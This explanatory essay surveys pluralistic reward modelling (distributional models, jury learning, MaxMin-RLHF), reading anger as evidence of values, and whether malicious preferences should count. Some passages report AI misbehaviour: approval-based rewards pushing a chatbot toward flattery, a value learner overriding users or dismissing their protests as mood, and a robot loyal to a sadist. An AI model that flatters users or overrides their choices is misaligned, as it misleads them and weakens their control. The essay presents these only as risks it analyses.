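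The best-performing distributional model predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, without assuming a bell curve. When the researchers ranked responses by the model's average scores, the harmful response ranked higher 32% of the time. When they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range, this fell to 13%. The model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This is a useful safety result, but the disagreement in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method can represent people whose values differ.

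Cautious scoring can also work against a minority. In the example with 70 and 30 people, the scores for B have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. A bell curve with those values puts the bottom 1% at about −7.7, compared with −0.4 for A, so a cautious developer would choose A, even though nobody values B at less than 0. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the minority's large gain makes a large loss for others look possible. A model that predicts a probability for each possible score can avoid this mistake.

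All of this assumes the model has learned the correct spread, which comparisons alone may not reveal. From a vote of seven to three, the model can learn only that the fraction inside Φ is about 0.52. The gap between the means could be 0.52, with squared standard deviations that add up to 1, or 5.2, with squared standard deviations that add up to 100. The vote also doesn't show whether people differ about A or about B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of this ambiguity remains however many comparisons a developer collects. For example, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes the same.

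Their solution is to add judgments of single responses against two fixed standards, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". The percentages of people who think a response meets each standard determine the bell curve's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the standards correspond to scores of −1 and 1. If 84% of people consider a response at least acceptable and 16% consider it good, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

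Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry model picked the better response 72% of the time, a model with means and variances did so 73% of the time, and the versions with anchors did so 78% to 82% of the time. However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying those models, and the spread that the anchors determined was not based on people's own ratings. Human annotators could supply such labels at extra cost.

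### Choosing whose votes count

A predicted spread shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues developed, addresses this by making the designer choose whose views the model should follow. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and details such as gender, race and politics.
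2. Ask the designer to specify a jury, for example six women and six men, or a jury with more Black members for comments about race.
3. Draw 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description, and average the predicted ratings of each jury's members.
4. Use the median of those 100 averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, 16 of which they could analyse. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37% of the time about the rest.

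There may be too little data to learn the views of small groups. Most annotators in this dataset had rated only about 20 comments, so the model has to use information from people who seem similar, much as a film recommendation system does. This could erase the differences that the designer wants to preserve. But in the tests, jury learning helped most where the standard model was least accurate. The average error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 points to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62.

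The model also learned differences between individuals, not only between groups. A version given each annotator's demographic details but not their identity had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard model and 0.61 for the full one. Most of the improvement came from differences between people within the same group, which is a good reason not to let one predicted "woman" or "conservative" represent the whole group. But when a group has too few annotators to fill the requested seats, the software rejects the request and advises the designer to collect more data.

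Jury learning gives the designer considerable power, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can challenge it. The annotators of a conventional dataset also act as a jury. In this dataset they were 74% white, but nobody had chosen that composition deliberately and few users would ever learn of it.

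### Training for the worst-off group

Jury learning produces verdicts about existing text, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes how the language model learns. To sort people into a fixed number of groups by how they vote, the method starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their votes, retrains each reward model on its group's votes, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the language model to raise that group's reward.

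Chakraborty and colleagues showed that an ordinary reward model can fail to predict a minority's preferences. With two equally large groups, the model predicted the votes of one group 67% of the time and the other 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than a coin toss for the minority. The researchers also proved that the loss to a group has a lower limit, which rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive.

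A language model trained on those lopsided votes beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences, but in only 45% judged by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The minority gained 15 percentage points in this test and the majority lost nothing, but GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. Real people are less consistent and don't divide as neatly into two groups.

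The size of the gain also depends on whether the groups are in conflict. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. Although the minority had dissented, its wishes were compatible with the majority's, and ordinary training had needlessly left them unmet.

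Real conflict is harder to resolve. In the example with 70 and 30 people, a model that maximizes the worse-off group's benefit would give response B about one time in eleven, because each group then receives an average benefit of 0.91. If B were worth only 1 unit to the minority, the model would give it half the time. The minority thus gets its preferred answer less often when it cares more, because it needs fewer such answers to match the majority's average benefit. Developers can't tell from comparisons whether the true value is 1 or 10, so the result depends on how they scale the two groups' scores, which is a moral decision even though it looks technical.

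Giving each group or each user a separate model would avoid the compromise, and Padmakumar and colleagues consider personalisation a promising path. But a model that learns what one person likes may learn to flatter them by telling them they are right, and OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows that rewards based on users' approval can contribute to this. Developers can partly address the problem by letting users choose the tone, length and level of detail while holding factual accuracy to a common standard. This protects facts better than values, because there is no agreed standard for when a model that shares someone's politics is respecting them and when it is flattering them. Distributional reward models and juries don't have to adapt to the individual user, so they largely avoid the problem.

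### When a model needs one answer

The argument that a deployed model needs one policy is strongest for safety rules, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Xu and colleagues reply that making one decision doesn't require recording only one opinion. When judges disagree, a court issues a single binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. Developers could likewise adopt one rule and record who disagreed and why. In the pet example, the model would always decline to list ways of hitting an animal, but the developer would still know that three in ten annotators had wanted a direct answer. If those annotators turned out to want help with a dog that bites, the model could decline and then suggest safer ways to train the dog.

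This reply is a large concession, because the dissenters still lose the decision, but it gives developers a reason to keep dissenting votes they don't intend to follow. Aroyo and Welty point out that labels can become outdated. In their example, annotators might have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. A developer who has kept the dissenting votes can see which labels were already disputed and check those first.

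## The case for interpreting anger as evidence about its cause

The case for interpreting anger is that people get angry when someone slights or blocks something they value, so a developer should try to find out what that was. A dissenting vote shows which response someone prefers, but an angry message may not show what its writer wants. Suppose a user finds out that a chatbot company has shared their conversations with advertisers, and writes that they hope the company burns to the ground. The user probably cares about privacy, and a developer would miss this by taking the message literally or deleting it as abuse.

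### Anger as a bid for better treatment

Interpreting anger as evidence about its cause works only if anger has fairly regular causes. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) tested one theory of those causes, the recalibrational theory, which Sell had developed with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. According to this theory, anger evolved as a way of bargaining, to make another person give one's interests more weight.

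They call this weight the welfare tradeoff ratio. It is the smallest benefit for which someone would impose a given loss on another person, divided by that loss. If a colleague's ratio towards you is 1/2, they would accept a gain of 1 unit that makes you lose 2, but not a gain of 4 that makes you lose 9, because 4/9 is less than 1/2. You get angry when someone's conduct implies a lower ratio than you feel entitled to.

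The theory therefore predicts more anger when the harm is greater, when the offender knew who they were harming, and when the offender gained less. The last prediction is the most surprising, because the rival equity theory predicts more resentment when the offender gains more.

To test this, the researchers asked people in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey to imagine missing a bus because someone pushed in front of them at a pay phone. The person who pushed in was calling to save a winning lottery ticket, worth $1,000 in one version and $5 in the other, or similar amounts in local currency. In all five countries, people were angrier when the ticket was worth less. The difference ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to 1.15 in the United States.

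The researchers also visited the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Shuar women more readily forgave someone for borrowing a cooking pot if she had used it to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation rather than for her husband. Men's anger about a borrowed chainsaw did not depend significantly on why it was borrowed. The researchers suspect they underestimated how much the Shuar value firewood, which was meant to be the trivial reason. In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated the study with 225 Brazilians and largely confirmed the original results.

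Everyone in these experiments was imagining an offence, so their answers may reflect their beliefs about anger more than anger itself. This is a bigger problem for the claim about evolution than for interpreting anger as evidence about its cause, which requires only a rough guide to what makes people angry.

The theory also suggests that an angry user may object to more than the loss. The user whose conversations went to advertisers may mind the exposure, how little the company gained, or not being asked. Sell and colleagues point out that a sincere apology often ends anger even without compensation, which suggests that people care about the other person's attitude as well as the damage. A developer could therefore learn from what calms a user down. If an apology and a promise to ask next time are enough, the user probably cared more about being consulted than about secrecy.

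How angry someone gets is a less reliable guide, because the treatment people expect depends partly on their power. This makes anger a flawed way to measure how much people care, which votes don't show. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology explains that if anger is for bargaining, people with more bargaining power should feel entitled to better treatment and get angry more easily. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises a study of American college students in which stronger men and more attractive women were more prone to anger. When two users suffer the same loss, the angrier one may just be used to getting their way. An AI system that took the strength of anger as a measure of harm would therefore favour people who already do well.

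### Apt anger and the wish for payback

Psychologists can explain what makes people angry without deciding whether the anger is justified. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits the facts, even when it makes things worse. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that it usually does. She opens with a 1965 debate at Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Buckley did not deny the injustices to Black Americans that Baldwin described, but he warned that Black anger would meet white violence.

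Anger is apt only when the angry person knows of a real moral violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking a meal would be out of proportion. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A person who knew that the world was unjust but felt nothing about it would be missing something, even if they always acted well.

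Srinivasan also imagines an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Similarly, a developer who discards angry feedback because it makes a model worse may be right about the training data and still have ignored the users' complaint. Srinivasan adds that bigots often dismiss people's anger by attributing it to their character, as when they call a woman shrill. A filter that scores messages only for hostility can have a similar effect, because it records the tone but not the grievance.

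Anger can be informative without being apt. If you are angry that a friend missed your party, though the friend never promised to come, your anger is unjustified but still shows that the party mattered to you. Aptness matters more when a developer decides whether to change anything. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) disputes that anger is apt only if the person's own reason for it matches the fact that justifies it. If she is right, a developer shouldn't dismiss a complaint merely because the user has misidentified what was wrong.

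The philosopher Martha Nussbaum views anger much less favourably. She argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the offender to suffer, and that this wish always involves a mistake. Either the angry person falsely believes that suffering will undo the harm, or they want to lower the offender's status, which is morally suspect. *Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) discusses these as the payback error and the status error. She makes an exception for what she calls Transition-anger, in which someone protests a wrong and turns to preventing the next one. If most anger is a wish for payback, interpreting it may mainly reveal desires that nobody should satisfy.

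Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition instead of revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain, but doesn't usually want the friend to suffer a broken leg. The power of apologies supports her, since an apology may offer only recognition. She also describes an "affective injustice", in which victims must choose between anger that fits their situation and conduct that would improve it. *Calm down, you'll make it worse* extends this criticism to Nussbaum, arguing that Transition-anger is itself a form of affective injustice.

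A developer can learn from anger without settling this dispute. The user who hopes the company burns may want revenge, recognition or both, but in each case the message is evidence that they value privacy.

### Judgments made in anger

Another objection is that angry people judge badly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls tests principles of justice against considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He sets aside judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

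Psychological research gives some support to the view that anger distorts judgment. In *Portrait of the Angry Decision Maker* (2006), Jennifer Lerner and Larissa Tiedens reviewed experiments in which anger made people more certain of their views, more optimistic about risks, quicker to blame individuals and more reliant on stereotypes. These effects could carry over to decisions unrelated to what caused the anger.

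Defenders of interpretation can accept all this because they distinguish an angry person's conclusions from the fact that the person became angry. Suppose the user also writes that the company's engineers are criminals who acted out of malice. Anger may well have distorted that judgment, but it can't have distorted the values the user held before learning about the data sharing, and the developer wants to infer those values.

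Anger carried over from something else is harder to deal with. If the user has just had an argument at home, the data sharing may have angered them when it would not have on another day, and the developer will look for the cause in the wrong place. One angry message is therefore weaker evidence than anger that returns whenever the same thing happens.

Relying only on calm judgments can also exclude the people a decision harms most, since they are often the most upset about it. Rawls could answer that they can give their judgment once they have calmed down. Developers could likewise ask an angry user again the next day, but they lose that chance if they simply delete the message.

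### From anger to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the inference from anger to values explicit:

P(values | anger, event) ∝ P(anger | values, event) × P(values)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies how common the values are by how likely someone with those values is to get angry at the event. Suppose 30% of users care about privacy. When users learn that a company has shared their data, 60% of those who care show anger, as do 5% of those who don't. The 5% includes people who misread the announcement or were already angry about something else.

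| | Cares about privacy | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability of showing anger | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| Probability after seeing anger | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.215. One angry message raises the probability that its writer cares about privacy from 30% to about 84%. A lack of anger is also evidence, and lowers the probability from 30% to about 15%.

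Now suppose the company starts giving a month's free service to anyone who complains angrily, and 40% of the users who don't care about privacy show anger too. The proportion of all users who are angry but don't care about privacy rises from 0.035 to 0.28, and the probability that an angry user cares about privacy falls to 0.18/0.46, or about 39%. That is only slightly above the original estimate of 30%. If both groups showed anger equally often, the developer would learn nothing from it.

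The developer partly controls how informative anger is. Giving angry feedback extra weight in training rewards people for showing anger, and once they notice, more of them will show anger whether or not they feel it.

People can also have reasons to hide anger. Srinivasan argues that anger is most likely to backfire for people already stereotyped as shrill or violent. Suppose that in one group only 20% of users who care about privacy show anger, while the figure for those who don't care remains 5%. Someone in this group who shows no anger still has a 27% chance of caring about privacy. A developer who applied the general figures would estimate 15% and conclude that the group cares much less than it does.

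### When showing anger pays

Research on negotiation gives some idea of how often anger wins concessions. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. In the first experiment, described in *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004), 128 students in Amsterdam each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, negotiating by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. A program played the buyer and made the same offers to everyone. After three of the rounds, the students read a message, supposedly from the buyer, about what the buyer intended to offer next. Depending on the group, the message expressed anger, happiness or no emotion.

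The students with an angry buyer gave way, whereas they would have become stubborn if anger were simply contagious. A second experiment showed that they gave way because they used the buyer's emotion to estimate the buyer's limits, much as a value learner would. Their inference was wrong because the buyer didn't exist. But they had little reason to suspect an act, since they had been told that the buyer didn't know the students could see the messages.

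When people do suspect an act, faking can backfire. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared faked anger, felt anger and no emotion. In one experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants selling a car watched a video of an actor playing the buyer. Those who saw felt anger thought the buyer was tough and asked for the lowest price. Those who saw faked anger trusted him less and asked for a higher price than those who saw no emotion.

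The felt anger in this experiment was also a performance. The actor made himself feel angry, a technique called deep acting, instead of only looking angry. A value learner that could detect sincerity perfectly would therefore still make mistakes, since people can make themselves feel real anger without a grievance.

*When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) found that fake anger led to less trust and higher demands only among people who are uncomfortable with contradictions. Responses to anger also vary by culture. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, expressing anger won larger concessions from European Americans but smaller ones from Asians and Asian Americans, apparently because the groups had different norms about when anger is appropriate.

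Feigned anger may do more harm in the long term. Four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* found that it brought little immediate benefit and did lasting damage, because it made the other side genuinely angry and reduced trust on both sides.

These deterrents are weaker when someone types to a chatbot. Hideg and van Kleef explain that people recognise fake emotions partly from awkward timing and lopsided facial expressions, which typed messages lack. A user may also have no continuing relationship with the chatbot to damage. Developers who reward anger should therefore expect more faking than negotiators do, although none of these experiments measured how often chatbot users fake it. Whether training on frustrated users' reactions improves a model also depends on much more than sincerity.

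### Wanted the harm, or was carried away?

The privacy calculation assumed that people who care about privacy are more likely to get angry when a company shares their data. This is common sense, but an AI system could not have learned it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with a simple model of a person, which has three parts:

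- The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation.
- The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation.
- The planner, p, is the process that turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

An observer can see only a person's policy and wants to know their reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that turns R into π (p(R) = π). A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π proves this. So even an AI system that could predict everything a person would ever do could not rule out any set of values from behavior alone.

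A less artificial example reverses both the values and the planner. Suppose one person wants money and is good at getting it, and another wants to be poor but is so bad at it that they always do whatever makes them richest. They behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any explanation of a person's behaviour, another fits equally well, in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of what they value.

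Anger makes the problem practical. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister one evening and tells his AI assistant to delete the only copies of her wedding photos. The next morning he asks the assistant to recover them. Two explanations fit:

| | He wanted the harm | He was carried away |
|---|---|---|
| What he values | Hurting her when he is angry, and peace with her when he is calm | Peace with her at all times |
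| How he chooses | He always does what he values most | He does what he values most when calm, and the opposite when angry |
| Predicted in the evening | He deletes the photos | He deletes the photos |
| Predicted in the morning | He tries to recover them | He tries to recover them |

Watching a hundred such quarrels wouldn't help the assistant choose between the two explanations, because both would predict every quarrel correctly. The order to delete the photos is a signal of what he valued at the time under the first explanation, and noise under the second.

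Choosing between them requires an assumption about which of the man's attitudes has authority. The obvious one is that he values whatever he would endorse after calming down, in which case the deletion is noise. Rawls's rule about upset and frightened people is an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a person's values and as reasonable conduct, and observation alone cannot supply them.

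But preferring the calm self is not always right. An employee who smiles at an insulting boss for ten years and then shouts at him once may have been hiding her real view all along. Her calm behaviour reflected her fear of losing the job. Her anger is evidence of what she values, because the shouting might be closer to what she would endorse if she felt safe. If the man would still endorse hurting his sister after careful reflection, the assistant would know what he wants, but not whether such a wish should count.

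When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the two versions are almost equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as one in which the person values nothing and just happens to act as they do. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and it is only a conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones. The basic theorem depends on neither that assumption nor the conjecture.

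In the privacy example, 21.5% of all users show anger, but different assumptions can produce the same total. Suppose that 70% of users care about privacy, and that 5% of those who care show anger, as do 60% of those who don't care. The total is still 21.5%, but the probability that an angry user cares about privacy falls from 84% to 16%. This version is implausible, because people don't usually get angry when nothing they value is at stake. But an AI system that had only counted angry messages would have no reason to reject it.

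Still, people understand each other's anger every day and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But the agreement is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Asking the man what he wants would help, but only if the assistant also assumes that his answer is sincere and considered.

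So the theorem doesn't rule out interpreting anger, but it does mean developers should state their assumptions. For example, once developers assume that anger usually follows a slight or a loss, they can use data to help learn which slights and losses people mind. The assistant could also avoid part of the problem by keeping the photos recoverable for a day. This matters little to the man if he wanted the harm, and saves the photos if he was carried away.

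Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using how a person reaches a decision as another source of evidence. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but Bob is betting confidently. She could be staying in because she wants his money and trusts her cards, or because she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and believes his confidence is justified. Her action is the same either way, but if an observer could see her calculating the odds from the cards, money would be the better explanation. This works only if the observer understands her thinking correctly, which is much harder with a human brain than with a short program.

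### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also looks beyond choices to emotions. He argues that a preference, in the economist's sense, describes what someone chooses but not why. In one psychological test, children can point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they know they will get the treats from the tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the larger number anyway, so their choices alone would suggest that they want fewer treats.

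Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that people attach good or bad feelings to because they associate those concepts with past rewards or harms. Emotions help form these associations by grouping events that look different but matter in the same way. For example, the death of a parent and the loss of a cherished possession can both cause sadness because something valuable is gone for good.

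Anger fits this account well. A user who was angry when a company shared their conversations may have come to associate bad feelings with strangers knowing about their private life. An AI system that had learned this association could predict that the user would dislike an assistant that remembers everything they say, even if they had never come across one. If the system had learned only that the user objected to advertisers, it would have much less evidence for that prediction.

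A value learner built this way would first learn what a person finds rewarding or unpleasant. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how the person would rank different outcomes. Where feelings conflict, Sotala suggests predicting how the person would resolve the conflict after considering each side. In the wedding photos case, the map might show affection for the sister and only a passing urge to hurt her, which would favour the view that the man was carried away.

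That conclusion also needs a normative assumption. Brain research distinguishes wanting something from liking it. Sotala gives priority to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Anger is a difficult case for this view because some people enjoy being angry. Srinivasan notes that Achilles, in the *Iliad*, calls anger sweeter than honey. If the man enjoyed deleting the photos, that enjoyment would support the opposite conclusion.

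Sotala also acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want a drug. Being carried away by anger is a similar problem, so the framework is underdeveloped on a point that is central to interpreting anger.

A system that interprets anger could decide that people don't mean what they say when they are angry, and so dismiss a protest against its own conduct as a passing mood. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system trying to satisfy an imperfectly rational person can do better, by its own measure, if it overrides that person's choices. Sotala's safeguard is to judge the system's actions by the same values it has learned, so that it isn't allowed to change someone's mind in a way they would reject. But if the system has misunderstood those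 values, it may also be wrong about what the person would reject. It would be safer for an assistant to stop whenever an angry user tells it to, and only then try to work out why they are angry.

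## Should a sincere wish to harm others count?

Suppose the man who deleted his sister's wedding photos never regrets it. A year later he is calm, knows all the facts and still wants her to suffer. A filter for careless votes should not remove this wish, because he means it, and interpreting the wish would not reveal a better motive. The developer has measured his preference correctly, so whether an AI system should give it any weight is a moral question.

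A wish like this involves conflict, because nobody can satisfy both the man and his sister. It need not involve anger or dissent, since people can hate calmly and a majority can share a hatred.

### Leaving malice out of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued that such wishes should count for nothing, in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). As a preference utilitarian, he wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, with everyone counting equally. But he first replaced people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, with their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. This step removes a wish to harm that someone has only because they were carried away. He then excluded some true preferences as well: "sadism, envy, resentment,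 and malice".

He argues that utilitarians owe other people consideration because of a general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of sheer malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". The man who hates his sister therefore keeps his full say about his own privacy or medical care. This is more selective than dropping an annotator from a dataset, which discards everything that person thinks.

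Harsanyi can keep the exclusion without giving up his principle that only a person's own preferences can settle what is good for that person. He can accept that revenge would be good for the avenger and still deny that anyone else should help provide it. He also needs the exclusion more than most, because he measures how much people want something partly by the risks they would take to get it. Without the exclusion, a man willing to risk ten years in prison for revenge would have a very strong claim.

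Harsanyi names the philosopher J. J. C. Smart as a utilitarian who disagrees with him. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist who enjoys the torment of other people he wrongly believes exist. Smart thought this pleasure was not bad in itself, and that sadism is bad because of the harm it normally leads to. On this view, a developer could count malice like any other wish and rely on the victim's suffering to outweigh it.

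Whether a wish to harm others outweighs the victims' suffering depends on how many people share it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If removing the minority pleases enough people, it increases total well-being. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the desire needn't be intense if there are enough Nazis. Suppose removal lowers each victim's well-being by 1,000 units and raises each bigot's by 1 unit. Removal then increases total well-being if there are more than 1,000 bigots per victim.

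Reward models are more exposed to this problem than Harsanyi's sum would be, because pooled votes don't record how much people care. The victims' suffering therefore counts for little, and a bare majority of mild bigots could decide the outcome.

### Preferences about what other people get

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He would ignore external preferences, whether kind or cruel. The entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy gives the reason as double counting. If two people want the same scholarship, each has one claim. If we also count a third person's wish for the first candidate to win, the first candidate's interest counts twice.

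If wishes about other people's choices have less standing than wishes about one's own, nobody has to judge motives. In their introduction, Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. His wish about her reading has less standing than his wish about his own because it concerns her, whether he is malicious, protective or pious.

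Critics doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of preference cleanly. Dworkin himself discussed a white student who prefers white classmates. The student's wish concerns his own education, but it rests on an opinion about who belongs at his school.

The rule has a more basic defect for human feedback, because annotators mostly judge replies to questions that somebody else asked, so nearly all their votes are external preferences. The seven people who voted against listing ways to hit a pet had nothing to gain. A developer who discarded every preference about how others fare would lose these votes along with the malicious ones. Dworkin was writing about how a government should distribute goods and opportunities, where his rule makes more sense than it does for cleaning preference data.

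Utilitarians embarrassed by sadism often fall back on rights, which forbid certain outcomes whatever people want. The political theorist Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls this retreat premature and looks for a remedy in the reasons behind preferences. He argues that we should see whether we can launder dirty preferences before discarding them altogether, and that we hesitate only because we know so little about what underlies them. Economists usually record how people rank outcomes but not why.

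Developers face the same choice between blocking harmful outcomes and filtering malicious preferences out of the training data. A rule against bullying can stop a chatbot from writing a cruel message about a classmate, but not from sneering at a beginner's question if cruel replies scored well in training. Filtering the data deals with the problem earlier, but it requires knowing the reasons for people's preferences, which developers seldom collect.

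### Nasty and envious people in the arithmetic

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, puts the problem into a simple formula. Russell, a computer scientist, wants AI systems to learn people's preferences and help satisfy them. He notes that a robot loyal to a sadist would look for ways to hurt other people, including illegal ones that nobody would detect. A robot that serves everyone has a different difficulty. Let w stand for a person's own well-being, and let C be a caring factor, which shows how much one person minds about the other:

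Alice's utility = w(Alice) + C(Alice for Bob) × w(Bob)

Bob's utility = w(Bob) + C(Bob for Alice) × w(Alice)

If a person's caring factor, C, is positive, they are kind. If it is zero, they are selfish, and if it is negative, they gain from the other's misfortune, which Russell calls negative altruism. A robot that maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities weights Bob's well-being by 1 plus Alice's caring factor, and Alice's well-being by 1 plus Bob's caring factor.

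Suppose Alice hates Bob, with a factor of −1.5, while Bob is fond of Alice, with a factor of 0.5. The three rules then give very different results:

| Rule | Weight on Alice's well-being | Weight on Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ignore hostile preferences (Harsanyi) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ignore all preferences about others (Dworkin) | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the robot would hurt Bob even if Alice got nothing else out of it. Under Harsanyi's rule, Bob is safe, but he still tends to end up with less than Alice because he is the nicer of the two. Russell thinks Bob would be content with this, since he cares about her. Dworkin's rule treats them equally but ignores Bob's affection.

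The formula also reproduces Williams's example. If 200 people each have a caring factor of only −0.01 towards Bob, and Bob's own well-being counts once, the total weight on his well-being is 1 − 2 = −1.

Russell sides with Harsanyi and thinks designers may reasonably build in a cautious bias against negative altruism. He is less sure about envy and pride, which he considers far more common than sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

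Envy works mathematically much like sadism, since an envious person gains when the other loses, but it is hard to isolate. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5 but also envies him, so that her utility falls by 0.3 for every unit by which he is better off than she is. Her utility is then 1.3 × w(Alice) + 0.2 × w(Bob). Only the ratio of the two weights affects her choices, so she chooses the same things as an Alice who feels no envy and has a caring factor of about 0.15. A developer who wants to remove envy would have to treat the two Alices differently, but can't tell them apart from their choices.

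Ignoring envy and pride might also remove too much. Many things people want, such as a medal or a place at a famous university, are valuable partly because others don't have them. A student who asks a chatbot for help coming top of the class is in effect asking for everyone else to come lower. Russell warns that pride may be essential to self-respect, and wants designers to study the consequences of ignoring it before they do so.

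### A survivor's demand for punishment

A woman asks a chatbot to help her write to a judge about the former partner who beat her. It offers two drafts, one asking for a long sentence and one asking for leniency, and she picks the first. If the developer records only who ends up worse off, her choice looks like malice, because the man spends years in prison and she gains nothing that the record shows. Her caring factor in Russell's formula would then be negative.

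Her reasons could be any of these, or a mixture:

| What she wants | What would show it | Is it malice? |
|---|---|---|
| To be safe from him | She would accept another way of keeping him away | No |
| To protect other women | She would lose interest in a long sentence if it deterred nobody | No |
| To have the wrong recognised | A conviction and a full admission would satisfy her | No |
| To see him get what he deserves | She would object to a sentence that was too harsh | Disputed |
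| To see him suffer | No sentence would be too harsh | Yes |

Dworkin's rule would keep the first reason, because the wish for her own safety is a personal preference, but it would discard the second, which is a wish to protect other people. Harsanyi's list does worse, at least as worded, because it includes resentment. People resent those who have wronged them, and Srinivasan's account of apt anger suggests that they can be right to do so. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished resentment from envy. Someone who resents another person's advantages must believe that they came from injustice or wrongdoing, whereas an envious person needs no such belief. A tenant who resents her landlord for keeping her deposit, for example, is claiming that the landlord wronged her, and others can check whether that is true.

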